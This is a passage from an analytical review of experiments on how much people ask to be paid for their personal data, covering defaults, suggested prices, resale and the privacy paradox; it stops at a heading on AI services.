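Daniel Solove, a law professor, argued in 2021 that the privacy paradox is a myth. According to Cofone, Solove objects that researchers have confused general attitudes with decisions in particular circumstances. Someone who says that privacy matters to her is talking about a large part of her life, and she doesn't contradict herself by giving a shop her date of birth, which only decides what that shop may know. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues compare this to someone who cares about the environment but does not read the label on everything she buys. Kirsten Martin and Helen Nissenbaum go further and argue that survey questions that leave out the context are too ambiguous for the answers to mean anything.

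The DVD data partly support this. A question to which 95 percent give the same answer cannot distinguish the students who chose Cologne from those who chose Frankfurt, but the question about income and colour could. The argument works less well for the eight students who disliked giving their income but gave it to one shop anyway, when another shop next to it on the desk charged the same price, because both their attitude and their choice were specific.

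Cofone puts more weight on a second argument, that people have no way of estimating the harm. The benefit of disclosing is immediate and known, but the harm depends on who buys or steals the data and what they do with it, which the person can't observe. In a survey he cites, 67 percent of American adults said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data. Such a person may take the voucher without being careless or insincere.

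His Starbucks voucher experiment, in which people could either decide at once whether to disclose or wait for more information, supports this less firmly than he suggests. When both were free, only 22 percent waited. When waiting cost a dollar, 14 percent paid it for the chance to learn more. When deciding early cost a dollar, 10 percent paid it to lock in the private option, as someone might if she did not trust herself to resist the money later. The difference between 14 and 10 percent, in groups of about 120, could easily be due to chance.

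Cofone relies mainly on another comparison. When deciding early cost a dollar, the share who waited rose to 61 percent, and he reads this as a preference for keeping one's options open. But a person with no interest in the extra information would also have waited to save the dollar, so the increase may show only that people wanted to avoid the charge.

If uncertainty is the cause, better information should help, but the evidence is mixed. Athey and colleagues found that telling people more about the privacy trade-offs did not bring their actions closer to their stated preferences. They conclude that "notice and choice", the standard approach of informing people and letting them decide, is unlikely to protect people. The shoppers at Carnegie Mellon, however, did pay more when they saw a simple rating for each shop. Perhaps a rating that lets people compare sellers at a glance helps them in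 a way that an account of the risks does not. These findings don't show whether the shoppers who saw the rating understood the harm any better.

Others think people give up their data because they believe they can't keep it private. In an EU survey that Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues cite, 58 percent agreed that there is no alternative to providing personal information if you want products or services. Someone who thinks a company will get her data anyway has no reason to pay to protect it, however much she minds. Her refusal to pay would then reflect doubt that paying would work, and she would be more willing to pay if she found the promise of protection more credible.

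Choices with something at stake are still clearly a better guide to who will pay or disclose than what people say. A publisher that set its budget by what noyb's respondents said would expect up to ten times as many subscribers as the German publisher got. The results of real choices have also carried over from one setting to another. Threatpost reports that when researchers followed the experiment on phone numbers with a field test of more than 2,300 people, the results confirmed the trends from the laboratory, although the test produced only 139 purchases and observations.

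People's choices are a guide only to choices of the same form. When the alternative costs €4.25, 99 percent of readers accept tracking. We could use that figure to predict fairly well what readers would do at another newspaper with the same pay-or-accept wall and a similar price, but we would be badly wrong about what the same readers would do if the newspaper added a button to refuse for free.

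## Selling a Facebook profile: defaults, suggested prices and information

Lin and Strulov-Shlain varied how a web page displayed people's options for selling their personal data, while keeping the options the same. In early 2022 they recruited 5,028 American Facebook users, two-fifths of them through advertisements on Facebook and the rest from Prolific, a panel of paid survey-takers. Each participant could sell five things to the researchers and to advertisers: their "About me" page, posts, likes, list of friends and followers, and earlier answers in the same survey.

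For each item, participants accepted or refused every price on a list, then typed the exact amount they wanted or said they would not sell at any price. The researchers told them there was a 2 percent chance that one of their answers would count. If one did, a random offer decided whether they sold, as in other price-list experiments. Those who sold downloaded the data from Facebook and sent it in.

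The page came in six versions, combining three defaults with two price ranges. Under the opt-out default, "yes" was preselected at every price, so people who wanted to keep their data had to change the answers. Under the opt-in default, "no" was preselected at every price, and under the third, nothing was preselected. The prices ran either from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100.

As the researchers told participants, the list had no effect on the offer and they could type any figure they liked. Everyone also practised on an imaginary gift card whose value was not on their list, $60 for people with the low range and $40 for people with the high one. A participant who knew what her posts were worth to her should have given the same answer on all six pages.

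### How far the page moved the price

In the published version of their study (2025), Lin and Strulov-Shlain report that an opt-out default lowers valuations by 22 percent compared with opt-in, and that a low range of suggested prices lowers them by 37 percent compared with a high range. Their 2023 working paper reported 14 to 22 percent for the default and 37 to 53 percent for the price range. The results differ because of how the researchers treated very high answers. Someone who refuses at any price gives no number to average, so the researchers chose a cap, and their statistical model treats any answer above it as at least that high.

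| Change to the page | Drop in valuations, $100 cap | Drop in valuations, $1,000 cap (the published figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out instead of opt-in | 14% (13%) | 22% (20%) |
| $0–50 list instead of $50–100 | 53% (41%) | 37% (31%) |

The figures outside the brackets are differences in logarithms, which Lin and Strulov-Shlain read directly as percentages. This works well for small effects but less well for large ones, so the brackets give the converted percentages. The best single estimate for the effect of the price range is therefore a drop of about 31 percent. With answers capped at $100, the low range lowered a typical price of about $66 by $16.

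Raising the cap shrinks the effect of the price range because more people refused to sell when they saw the low range. Of those who saw prices up to $50, 21.2 percent refused to sell at any price, compared with 15.5 percent of those who saw prices up to $100. Lin and Strulov-Shlain suggest that low prices offend some people, or that people whose price is far above $50 find it easier to refuse than to think of a number. A buyer who lists only low prices may pay most people less for their data but lose some sellers altogether.

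Nobody saw a list that ran from $0 to $100, so the experiment cannot show whether the low range lowered prices or the high range raised them. It does show that people's prices were not arbitrary. With answers capped at $100, they wanted $42.10 on average for their survey answers and $64.60 for their list of friends and followers. The differences between items were about as large when the researchers looked only at the first item each person priced. People also asked more for a longer history of posts and likes. Nearly a third of participants would not sell their list of friends at any price, but only 7 percent refused to sell their survey answers and 3.7 percent would not sell anything.

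The practice round suggests why the range mattered so much. The researchers recorded how far each person's practice price was from the gift card's stated value. When they adjust for that error, the effect of the range on the price of data falls from $16.10 to $4.90, and in the logarithmic version it disappears. For the adjustment to have this effect, the low-range group's practice prices must have been roughly $16 lower, relative to the card's value, than the high-range group's. So the range seems to have changed the price of a gift card of known value about as much as it changed the price of a Facebook page. That looks more like a habit of assuming that a sensible answer must be on the list than like uncertainty about privacy. The habit would still matter to a company that buys data, since its customers will have it too.

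The numbers people see influence the prices they give for most things. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 estimates, finds that arbitrary numbers have a large effect on people's judgments. Maniadis looked at 53 studies of willingness to pay and willingness to accept and found a moderate effect, which was smaller when people were selling and about the same whether or not real money was at stake. If this is right, an incentive-compatible procedure does little to stop the numbers shown alongside a question from influencing people's valuations.

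### Who the extra sellers are

A company that wants as much data as possible would choose the opt-out default and the low price range. But a large sample is less useful if it is unrepresentative, and a persuasive page can make a sample more or less representative.

Suppose 100 low-income and 100 high-income people have profiles to sell. On a neutral page, 30 of the low-income people would sell for $25, 40 for $45 and 30 for $65. Of the high-income people, 20 would sell for $25, 30 for $45, 30 for $65 and 20 for $85. A persuasive page lowers every low-income person's price by $20 and every high-income person's by $10. The buyer wants to know how much people spend online each month. Low-income people spend $20 and high-income people $60, so the true average is $40.

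| Offer | Page | Low-income sellers | High-income sellers | Low-income share | Average spending in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | Neutral | 30 | 20 | 60% | $36 |
| $30 | Persuasive | 70 | 20 | 78% | $29 |
| $80 | Neutral | 100 | 80 | 56% | $38 |
| $80 | Persuasive | 100 | 100 | 50% | $40 |

At $30, the persuasive page nearly doubles the amount of data but makes the estimate worse, because it persuades only low-income people, who were already too large a share of the sellers. At $80, every low-income person sells anyway, so the page can only add the missing high-income people. The result also depends on how much the page lowers each group's prices. If it lowered high-income people's prices by $20 and everyone else's by $10, the $30 offer would bring in 30 more high-income people and nobody else.

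A buyer who knows each seller's income can correct for the imbalance by giving high-income sellers more weight. At $30, the reweighted data from the persuasive page would be about as precise as a balanced sample of 62 people, compared with 48 for the neutral page. The 40 extra sellers gained through persuasion would therefore add only about as much precision as 14 more people in a balanced sample. If the buyer does not know the incomes, the extra data makes the estimate look more precise but leaves it biased.

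The Facebook users resembled the people in the example. Lin and Strulov-Shlain used a causal forest, a machine-learning method, to estimate how strongly each kind of person responded to the page. People with lower valuations responded more to the price range (a correlation of −0.46), but valuations were almost uncorrelated with responses to the default (−0.04). Younger, poorer and less educated participants asked for less money and were more easily influenced. *It's education, not gender* (Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky, 2017) likewise found that less educated people were more influenced by a suggested number when they named a wage for a task. Part of the price-range correlation may arise because the effects are measured proportionally, and a $10 change is a larger share of a $20 price than of an $80 one.

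Lin and Strulov-Shlain then simulated a buyer who offers everyone the same price, from $25 to $90, and measured how far the sellers differed from all participants in characteristics such as income, age and education. In the 2023 version, switching from the page that collected the most data to the page that distorted the sample least reduced this bias by 46.5 percent on average and the amount of data by 7.7 percent. As in the example, the difference between the two pages shrank as the offer rose. The choice of page therefore matters more to a new company buying its first data than to one that already has data on nearly everyone.

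Whether the switch is worth making depends on what the buyer uses the data for. The 2024 working paper concludes that the less biased page is better unless the value of the data is about 28 times as sensitive to its volume as to its bias. That threshold appears to be too high, because the paper's formula for the best offer leaves out the payments to new sellers. A buyer that raises its offer has to pay them as well as paying more to everyone who would have sold anyway. In the median simulation, a 1 percent higher offer brings in 0.78 percent more sellers and lowers the bias by 1.38 percent. Changing the page removes 4.76 percent of the bias for every 1 percent of sellers lost. The paper's threshold is (4.76 + 1.38) ÷ (1 − 0.78), or about 28. With the missing payments included, it becomes 4.76 × (1 + 0.78) + 1.38, or about 10. Many buyers would still do better with the less biased page, but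 the case for it is weaker than in the paper.

### The price of a whole profile

In *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data*, Collis, Moehring and colleagues (2022) asked for everything in the account, including photos and the private messages that Lin and Strulov-Shlain did not try to buy. In the summer of 2021 they surveyed 4,149 Facebook users through the polling company YouGov, chosen to represent American internet users. Participants, who had all passed a test on how the BDM method worked, used it to name the least they would accept. The researchers did not tell them how high the random payment might be. The draw selected 18 people to hand over their data, and 14 did so.

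The median price was $750. Answers clustered at the two ends, with many people asking for less than $250 and about a quarter asking for $10,000 or more. Collis and colleagues interpret the very high prices as refusals, which seems right because participants who understood the method would know that such a price made a sale very unlikely. In Lin and Strulov-Shlain's experiment, the average prices for the four Facebook items add up to about $229, with each answer capped at $100. The two studies differ in what they tried to buy and how they asked, so we cannot attribute the gap between $229 and $750 to the private messages alone.

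The median price was $1,000 for White participants and $500 for Black participants, and $1,000 for men and $558 for women. People with higher incomes also asked for more. The differences by race and gender remained after the researchers adjusted for income, education, Facebook use and beliefs about privacy. Lin and Strulov-Shlain also found that people with higher incomes asked for more, but in their experiment women asked for more than men.

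After naming a price, each participant read one of two facts and could then change the price. Some read that Facebook expected to earn about $400 from each North American user over the next three years. Others read that users affected by a privacy lawsuit in 2020 had each received $400. Of all participants, 28.6 percent changed their price, including 53 percent of those who had asked for less than $400.

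| Price asked for the whole profile | Before the information | After the information |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $400 | 39.1% | 29.9% |
| Exactly $400 | 0.9% | 7.3% |
| More than $400 | 60.0% | 62.8% |

Almost everyone who revised their price raised it. Prices that started above $400 hardly changed as a group. Women, Black participants and people on lower incomes were each about five percentage points more likely to revise than others, partly because more of them had started below $400. People who trusted the free market to protect privacy were ten percentage points more likely to revise. The information narrowed the price gaps between groups by only about a sixth, so most of the difference between rich and poor sellers, and between Black and white sellers, must have some other cause.

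Collis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 652 members of the Data Dividend Project, a group founded by the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang to make technology companies pay people for their data. Their median price was higher, at $1,000, but 29.4 percent of them revised their price, nearly the same share as in the general sample, which suggests that caring about the subject did not make them much surer of it.

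### A correction or a cue

Collis and colleagues interpret the revisions as a sign that people lack information and sometimes ask too little as a result. They do not claim to have found the true value of anyone's data, and they acknowledge in an earlier draft that the figures participants read were for something similar but not identical to what the participants were selling.

Facebook's revenue is a poor reason for Ruth to revise her price. If she would sell her profile for $100 but asks for $400 because Facebook will earn that much, she only loses sales she would have welcomed, as she did when she asked too much for her log. The information should change her answer only if it changes her view of the harm, or if she was holding out for a better buyer.

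The lawsuit is more relevant, because a settlement gives some indication of how much harm misuse can cause. Among participants whose price was below $400, 55 percent changed it after reading about the lawsuit, compared with 49 percent after reading about revenue. Participants who read about the lawsuit also more often wrote that their data was too sensitive to sell, while those who read about revenue more often wrote about what it was worth. So some people probably reconsidered the risk, but if that were the main reason for revising, the revenue figure should have had much less effect than it did.

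The table also shows signs of copying. The share asking for $400 or more rose by 9.2 points, and people asking for exactly $400 accounted for 6.4 of those points. When the researchers invited another 251 people to revise their answers without giving them any information, only 2.3 percent did. But in a 2022 version of Wu and colleagues' study of data brokers, 15 to 16 percent of the control group revised what they would pay for deletion.

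Collis and colleagues argue that people were not simply moving their prices towards the number they were shown, because those who had asked for $1,000 would then have lowered theirs. This is a fair objection to anchoring as the whole explanation, but it applies equally to the idea that people were learning what their data is worth. Someone who learns that a profile earns Facebook $400 has as much reason to lower a price of $1,000 as to raise a price of $100.

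A better explanation is that participants treated $400 as a floor, because people don't like to sell for less than the going rate. That would explain why prices rose rather than fell, why so many landed on exactly $400, and why two different facts had similar effects. It doesn't explain the people who raised their price but still asked for less than $400. About 21 percent of all participants started below $400 and revised, but the share below $400 fell by only 9 points, so more than half of this group must have raised their price without reaching $400. They may have given the new figure some weight without fully believing that it applied to them.

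A seller can reasonably want a fair share, and if she would now feel cheated by anything under $400, her minimum price has risen. But that price reflects her sense of fairness as well as her wish for privacy, and it will change again if she hears a different figure. Participants revised their prices right after reading the figure they were given, so the experiment cannot show whether the new prices would have lasted a week.

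## Which data people guard, and why

The prices people put on their data may be unsteady, but people mind giving up some kinds more than others. In the Facebook experiment, for example, sellers were more reluctant to give up their lists of friends than other data. Prince and Wallsten made the widest comparison, covering nine kinds of data, plus text-message advertising, in the United States, Germany, Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico.

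The 15,600 completed surveys were split evenly between wireless carrier, bank, smartphone and Facebook versions. Each respondent made ten hypothetical choices between three or four offers, which differed in the data the company could sell.

Their model estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an offer's appeal. In the American carrier survey, each extra dollar a month raised an offer's score by 0.125, and sharing location lowered it by 0.311. Dividing 0.311 by 0.125 gives about $2.50, the monthly payment that would just make up for sharing location. The table gives these payments in dollars, adjusted for differences in local prices.

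| Data, and the company that would share it | United States | Germany | Lowest and highest in the four Latin American countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank balance (bank) | $4.99 | $15.43 | $5.08 to $9.96 |
| Cash withdrawals (bank) | $3.03 | $13.42 | $3.12 to $6.72 |
| Fingerprint (smartphone) | $6.13 | $5.86 | $4.68 to $12.90 |
| Voiceprint (smartphone) | $3.18 | $4.12 | $1.32 to $4.78 |
| Text messages (Facebook) | $4.91 | $8.01 | $3.41 to $6.86 |
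| Contacts (carrier) | $6.66 | $9.18 | $5.25 to $8.50 |
| Contacts (Facebook) | $3.55 | $8.09 | $0.52 to $2.30 |
| Browsing history (carrier) | $4.25 | $4.84 | $2.70 to $4.67 |
| Location (carrier) | $2.50 | $3.51 | $1.84 to $3.84 |
| Location (smartphone) | $1.20 | $2.58 | −$0.24 to $0.77 |
| Receiving adverts (smartphone) | $1.06 | $1.05 | −$3.19 to −$0.04 |

Averaged over all six countries, people want the most money for sharing their bank balance, at $8.44 a month, followed by their fingerprints at $7.56. Location is near the bottom at $1.82, and people want almost nothing for receiving adverts. Colombians would apparently pay to get them.

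The amounts in the table are less reliable than their order. Respondents were offered at most $4.25 a month in the United States and €4.25, or about $5.50, in Germany. Four of the American prices and six of the German ones are above those limits, so no respondent accepted or refused them. They rest on the assumption that a fifteenth dollar would sway people as much as the first.

Germans asked for about three times as much money as Americans did to share a bank balance. Part of the gap arises because converting to dollars raises every German figure by 30 percent, and because Germans gave slightly less weight to money in the bank survey. In the model's own units, Germans were about twice as reluctant as Americans to share a balance. Germans also stood out in the Facebook survey, but they asked for slightly less than Americans did to share fingerprints.

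How much people want for their data also depends on which company is asking. Colombians wanted ten times as much from their carrier as from Facebook for the same list of contacts. Prince and Wallsten point out that either company could sell the list to the same buyers, and suggest that people may trust carriers less. Respondents may also have assumed that Facebook already had their contacts.

People's rankings of data types are more consistent than the prices they put on them. In the Technology Policy Institute's follow-up analysis, *Citizens Around the World Have Similar Data Privacy Preferences, At Least Relatively*, about 97 percent of the correlations between groups were positive, and most were close to one. In *Unpacking privacy*, Skatova, McDonald and colleagues (2023) had people value or rank data types in five different ways, and most participants put them in much the same order each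 time. This fits Lee and Weber's results.

Half of Prince and Wallsten's respondents first read a statement about the benefits of letting other companies use their data for advertising. It made no consistent difference to their valuations, and the researchers conclude that people's valuations are fairly stable. This seems at odds with the Facebook experiment, where changing the price list shifted valuations by about a third. But the statement contained no figure for people to copy, and the test could have missed a sizeable effect. The statement raised Americans' valuations of their bank balance data by an estimated $2.67 a month, with a margin of error of about $3.70 either way.

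### Age and sex

Women usually asked for more than men. In the United States, women wanted $8.20 a month to let Facebook use their texts, while men wanted $3.07. Prince and Wallsten's appendix contains several exceptions to this pattern, although they write that there are none. Colombian men, for instance, asked for more than Colombian women to share their bank balance. The two studies that bought Facebook data differed on which sex asked for more.

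Age made a larger difference, at least in the United States. Americans aged 45 or over wanted $15.45 a month to let their carrier share their contacts, while younger Americans wanted $2.27. For a bank balance, the figures were $8.86 and $2.24. In Colombia, however, younger people wanted more money from their carrier than older people did for contacts, location and browsing history. In Germany, younger people wanted slightly more for every kind of smartphone data.

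Older Americans' prices were all higher, possibly because they care less about a few dollars a month. Each price measures reluctance to share data relative to how much people care about money, so caring less about money would by itself raise every price. The published prices cannot show how much of the gap comes from stronger feelings about privacy. Prince and Wallsten found no consistent difference by income.

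### Two reasons to keep data private

Someone might refuse to share her bank balance because she thinks it is nobody else's business, or because she expects a lender to use it against her. The economist Gary Becker noted in 1980 that people can have both motives. Lin (2022), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, was the first to measure them separately. The first is an intrinsic preference, a taste for privacy that does not depend on what a firm does with the data. The second is an instrumental preference, the loss a person expects from how a firm will act once it knows her type, such as whether she is a safe driver.

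Write c for the taste, T(silent) for what the firm gives people who refuse, and T(type) for what it gives people once it knows their type. A person shares her data if the payment P is larger than both motives together:

P > c + [T(silent) − T(type)]

The part in brackets is the instrumental preference. It is negative for anyone who gains from what their data reveals about them. Suppose an insurer pays $5 for a year of driving data. It then gives a $20 discount to safe drivers who share their data, no discount to risky drivers who share it, and an $8 discount to drivers who refuse.

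| Driver | Taste for privacy | Loss from being known | Least she would accept | Shares for $5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, mild taste | $10 | −$12 | −$2 | Yes |
| Safe, strong taste | $20 | −$12 | $8 | No |
| Risky, no taste | $0 | $8 | $8 | No |
| Risky, mild taste | $10 | $8 | $18 | No |

A safe driver may refuse to share her data because she values privacy for its own sake, so an insurer that treated her refusal as a sign of risk would be wrong. That inference would work if nobody valued privacy this way, because then only risky drivers would refuse. The saying that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear relies on the same reasoning.

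### How Lin measured them

Studying people who withhold data is difficult because researchers usually cannot see what was withheld. Lin avoided this problem by asking for the information first and for permission to share it afterwards. In the first stage, members of an online panel answered a University of Chicago survey about smartwatches, their plans to buy digital devices, and personal details such as income, education and children. They could decline any question, and did not yet know they would be asked to share their answers.

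In the second stage of Lin's experiment, a fictional smartwatch maker asked participants to share their answers. They ticked which of nine items they were willing to share, and each one raised their chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point. The cards were worth $33 on average, so sharing an item earned about 33 cents on average. For one group, the payment was the same whatever the answers revealed. The other group learned that the firm wanted high-income customers who planned to buy a device, and that it would pay more to people whose data fitted that profile and less to the rest.

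The first group had nothing to gain or lose from what its data revealed, so its choices reflect only the taste for privacy. The difference between the groups measures the instrumental preference, which comes from what people stand to gain or lose. After cleaning, the sample had 2,583 people. When the boxes were ticked by default, almost everyone shared everything, so the main estimates come from the participants whose boxes started empty.

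| Item | Average price of the taste for privacy | Price that 97.5% of people would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Children | $2.37 | $4.31 |
| Income | $1.87 | $3.82 |
| Plans to buy a device | $1.83 | $5.08 |
| Education | $1.23 | $2.85 |
| Postcode | $0.99 | $2.92 |
| Race | $0.98 | $2.95 |
| Relationship status | $0.69 | $2.89 |
| Age | $0.26 | $2.72 |
| Gender | $0.14 | $2.19 |

Lin's 2020 draft summarizes people's valuations as $0 to $5 per item, though some people would apparently share their age or gender for nothing. The average person values all nine items together at $10.34. To get 97.5 percent of people to share each item, a firm would have to pay every customer $29.72 for the full set. Few people would ask that much for the set unless the same people value their privacy most on every item.

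These amounts depend heavily on the model. Among people who received a payment, 53 percent shared information about their children, which suggests that the typical price was no more than about 33 cents. The model's median is $2.07. The estimates differ largely because offering any payment at all raised sharing by about 20 percentage points, and the model does not count all of that jump as a response to the money, because it estimates what a dollar is worth to people by comparing larger and smaller gift cards. Which figure is nearer the truth depends on whether the jump would last once people were used to being paid.

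Lin also concludes that people accurately judge the financial consequences of sharing their data when the firm explains them plainly. Revealing an income or a plan to buy that was one step higher raised a participant's chance of winning by two percentage points, and participants behaved as if the gain were about 2.1 points for income and 1.9 for buying plans. But the margins of error run from close to zero to nearly four points, so although people evidently responded to the incentive, they may have weighed it at much less or much more than its true size.

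### What a firm can infer from a refusal

Whether refusers are the people with something to hide depends on how the two motives vary across the population. Lin shows that refusal points in the expected direction if

ρ + σₜ/σ_c > 0

where σₜ is the spread of the instrumental preference, σ_c is the spread of the taste for privacy, and ρ is the correlation between them. If the taste varies twice as much as the financial stakes, for example, refusal misleads the firm whenever the correlation is below −0.5, meaning that the people who would gain most from being known also tend to be the most private.

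In the experiment, people with definite plans to buy a device were more likely to share that fact when it paid them to, so the shared data over-represented keen buyers, though the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). High earners had more to gain from revealing their income, but they also had a stronger preference for privacy. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so the incomes people shared did not differ significantly from those of the whole sample. The income result is a little shaky because Lin's 2021 draft describes people with a strong preference for privacy as wealthier in one place and less wealthy in another.

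Lin then simulated a firm using the shared data to set a smartwatch price for each customer. With everyone's data, the best price averaged $199.05. With only the shared data, the firm would charge $179.22 on average, because it would underestimate what the people who refused were willing to pay. If the firm also considered who had refused, the average would rise to $194.26.

So the firm could learn a good deal from refusals about the average customer, but very little about any particular one. Accounting for refusals reduced its loss from incomplete data only slightly, from $2,441 to $2,384 per thousand customers, because the people who refused were so different from each other.

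The simulation also suggests that paying people enough to overcome their taste for privacy would often cost a firm more than the data is worth to it. The missing items were worth about 27 cents each to the smartwatch maker, less than the average price of seven of the nine items.

### When the buyer can sell the data on

Lin's participants knew what the smartwatch maker wanted the data for. Real buyers of data often resell it, and the person it describes gets none of the proceeds. In *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, Wu (2025) tested whether people mind this. The 1,188 participants came from Cornell University's pool of research volunteers. Their average age was about 24, and most were students.

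They took a 50-item personality test that scored them on traits such as extraversion and emotional stability. Wu then offered to pay them to let other participants see their scores with their names attached. They accepted or refused each of five prices from $0.01 to $2.99, in four situations presented in random order. Wu carried out one of the four for real. Everyone faced the first, second and fifth situations in the table, and about a third of the sample faced each of the others.

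| What the participant learned | Refused every price | Odds of refusing, compared with the first row | Extra price asked by those who shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person will receive the data | 21% | | |
| 30 people will receive it | 29% | 1.55 times | $0.10 |
| One person will receive it and can make money from it | 37% | 2.02 times | $0.25 |
| One person will receive it and can sell it to another participant | 39–42% | 2.23 times | $0.39 |
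| One person will receive it and can sell it to a third party | 39–42% | 2.83 times | $0.39 |
| 30 people will receive it and can each sell it | 39–42% | 3.21 times | $0.40 |

The odds are the number who refused divided by the number who shared, so odds 2.83 times as high mean that the share refusing roughly doubled. People objected more to one recipient who could profit than to 30 who could not. More people refused in the fourth situation, even though only two participants would have the scores and both came from the same pool as the 30. Neither a dislike of being seen nor a fear that outsiders are more dangerous easily explains that.

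Bargaining with a recipient who stands to gain shouldn't explain it either, because a random draw set the price, as with Ruth's log. Wu suggests that people may think it unfair for someone else to profit from information about them, or may feel that the data still belongs to them after they have sold it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Seeing several situations in a row probably made the effect larger. When Wu looked only at each person's first decision, the odds of refusing were about 1.6 times as high with resale as without it, which was still a statistically significant difference. However, resale barely changed the prices people asked, and its effect was no longer clearly larger than that of having 30 recipients. Wu argues that people need something to compare an offer with before they can say how much they mind it. But people facing a real request usually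 see only one offer, so the smaller effect may better predict what they would do.

Prince and Wallsten told respondents in each offer that the company could sell their data to anyone, so the respondents' prices include any dislike of resale. The prices would probably have been lower for a company that promised to keep the data to itself.

### A payment for expected financial harm

Suppose a firm pays a person exactly the money she can expect to lose if it uses her data. In Lin's formula, this payment covers the instrumental part of her preference for privacy but not her taste for privacy itself. Only people whose taste for privacy is zero or negative would accept the offer.

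For gender, Lin estimates that the median taste is worth less than a cent, so about half of people would be satisfied. For income, 97.5 percent of people have a taste worth more than 94 cents, so almost everyone would be underpaid. The average shortfall would be $1.87 for income and about $10 for all nine items. A firm could cover it with a modest supplement if it knew whom to pay.

Part of this shortfall may be financial. Lin's 2020 draft counts a vague worry about misuse, such as identity theft, as intrinsic if it is unrelated to the firm's stated purpose. A firm that included identity theft and unforeseen uses in its estimate of the harm would account for some of what Lin calls taste.

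People also differ too much for one payment to suit everyone. If reluctance to share a bank balance follows a bell curve, as Prince and Wallsten assume in one version of their model, about a quarter of Americans would not mind sharing theirs, and about one in six would want more than $12 a month.

Expected harm explains resistance to resale less easily, because it depends on who might misuse the data and how likely that is, not on the recipient's profit. In Wu's experiment, the recipient's chance to profit increased refusals more than adding 28 readers did. People who refuse because of the profit might accept a share of the proceeds, but Wu did not offer them one.

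## Selling data to researchers and AI developers

Researchers who study social media used to collect posts from the platforms, but companies such as Twitter (now X) have charged more and more for that access. One alternative is data donation, in which users download their own records and give them to researchers for free. Few people volunteer, and many of those drop out. In *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025), Alizadeh and Gilardi tested whether a small payment would make people more willing to share, and whether a marketplace where users can sell the same file to many buyers would increase willingness further.

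### What X users said they would sell

The study consists of two online experiments, each with 1,250 Americans who had tweeted more than four times in the past year. In the first, a control group said whether they would donate their X archive. Four other groups could sell it to university researchers, either to a single buyer or in a marketplace, at suggested prices of $0.25 to $1 or $1 to $1.75. Everyone read that a tool would first remove sensitive data.

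Payment raised the share of people willing to hand over the archive by 12 to 25 percentage points, depending on the group. In Lin's smartwatch experiment, offering any payment had raised sharing by about 20 points. The amount seems to have mattered less than whether people were paid, since the marketplace attracted no more sellers with the higher price range than with the lower one.

People in the marketplace groups were 6.8 percentage points more likely to sell than people with a single buyer (p = 0.035), a small increase given how much more they could earn. A marketplace sale went through only if at least 25 researchers would pay the seller's price, so a successful sale at $1 would earn at least $25. But at least 25 strangers would also read the seller's archive, and Wu's experiment with personality scores found that a larger audience deters people.

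Alizadeh and Gilardi report that nearly 64 percent of marketplace participants asked for an amount within the suggested range, far below the $5 to $10 that earlier studies offered for X data. But each buyer would pay that amount, so with the required 25 buyers, the seller would receive between $6.25 and $25 in total at the lower range, which is no less than the earlier offers.

The 64 percent also doesn't describe everyone in the experiment, because only participants who first agreed to sell for 25 cents went on to name a minimum price. Anyone who wanted $10 would have refused and never named a price. About two-thirds of participants agreed to sell, so if the 64 percent is a share of them, roughly four in ten of all participants would have taken less than $2 from each buyer. People who agreed to 25 cents and then named a minimum of 80 cents contradicted themselves, perhaps because they took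 the second question as a chance to suggest a good price.

The suggested range had no statistically significant effect on the prices people asked. This is surprising because a similar change to a list lowered Facebook users' prices by about a third. A few very high answers could have hidden an effect.

In the second experiment, the buyers were either university researchers or small and medium-sized companies, and only some groups had the tool for removing sensitive data. Participants were 5.5 points more willing to sell to researchers, but the margin of error is about six points. The tool made no significant difference. Alizadeh and Gilardi see this as another case of the privacy paradox, but the reasons people gave for refusing suggest a simpler explanation.

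| Reason for refusing | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to know who would use the data | 60% | 66% |
| Wanted to know the purpose of the study | 58% | 64% |
| Unsure what the X archive contains | 45% | 40% |

People who refused could choose more than one reason. Deleting sensitive data doesn't address the two most common reasons, so it is not surprising that the tool failed to persuade them.

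None of the participants sold anything. At the end, the researchers told them that they would not have to share their archives. The random-price procedure looked real, so people who believed in it had a reason to answer carefully, but nobody had to find, download and upload a file. Their answers are stated intentions, even if the participants thought they were binding.

### Amazon histories that people handed over

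Berke, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users*, asked 6,325 people to share their Amazon purchase histories. Participants downloaded their histories and loaded them into the survey page, where software removed names and payment details. The researchers then asked for permission to collect the rest, which included the date, price and title of every purchase. No purchase data left participants' computers unless they agreed, and they received their basic pay either way. The researchers warned that they might publish the data and that someone who knew a few of a participant's purchases might be able to identify that participant.

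The researchers offered some participants no bonus for sharing their data and others between $0.05 and $0.50. They went no higher because they worried that a larger bonus might pressure poorer participants. Half the participants could scroll through every row of their own data before deciding, while the other half saw only the column headings.

More than 5,000 people, about four in five, shared their Amazon purchase histories. That is higher than the share of X users who said they would sell their data, although the two groups were deciding about different data. The Amazon participants had already done the tedious part of the study when they were asked to share, and anyone who disliked the idea could leave at the start, so the share among all Amazon customers would surely be lower. Still, most participants shared five years of purchase history for 50 cents or less beyond their basic pay.

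Larger bonuses persuaded more people to share their data, and Berke and colleagues found that showing people the rows of their data could be about as persuasive as a bonus. This is consistent with the X experiments, in which more than two in five people who refused did not know what their archive contained. Telling people what happens to their data afterwards may make them less willing to share it. In an earlier study that Berke and colleagues mention, telling people how a company would process their data raised the minimum payment they would accept by at least 35 percent, though the information may simply have reminded them about privacy.

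To compare real and hypothetical choices, the researchers asked everyone who refused whether they would share in the future for a series of larger bonuses. Money had about six times as much effect on the real decisions as on the hypothetical ones. But the hypothetical question went only to people who had just refused, the most reluctant participants, and money might have influenced them less even with a real bonus.

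Women and less educated people were more likely to share. Most participants approved of researchers using purchase data and disapproved of government agencies using it. The researchers had warned that they might publish the files, so people who shared either accepted a use that many of them disliked or had not thought about it.

### Giving data to an AI service

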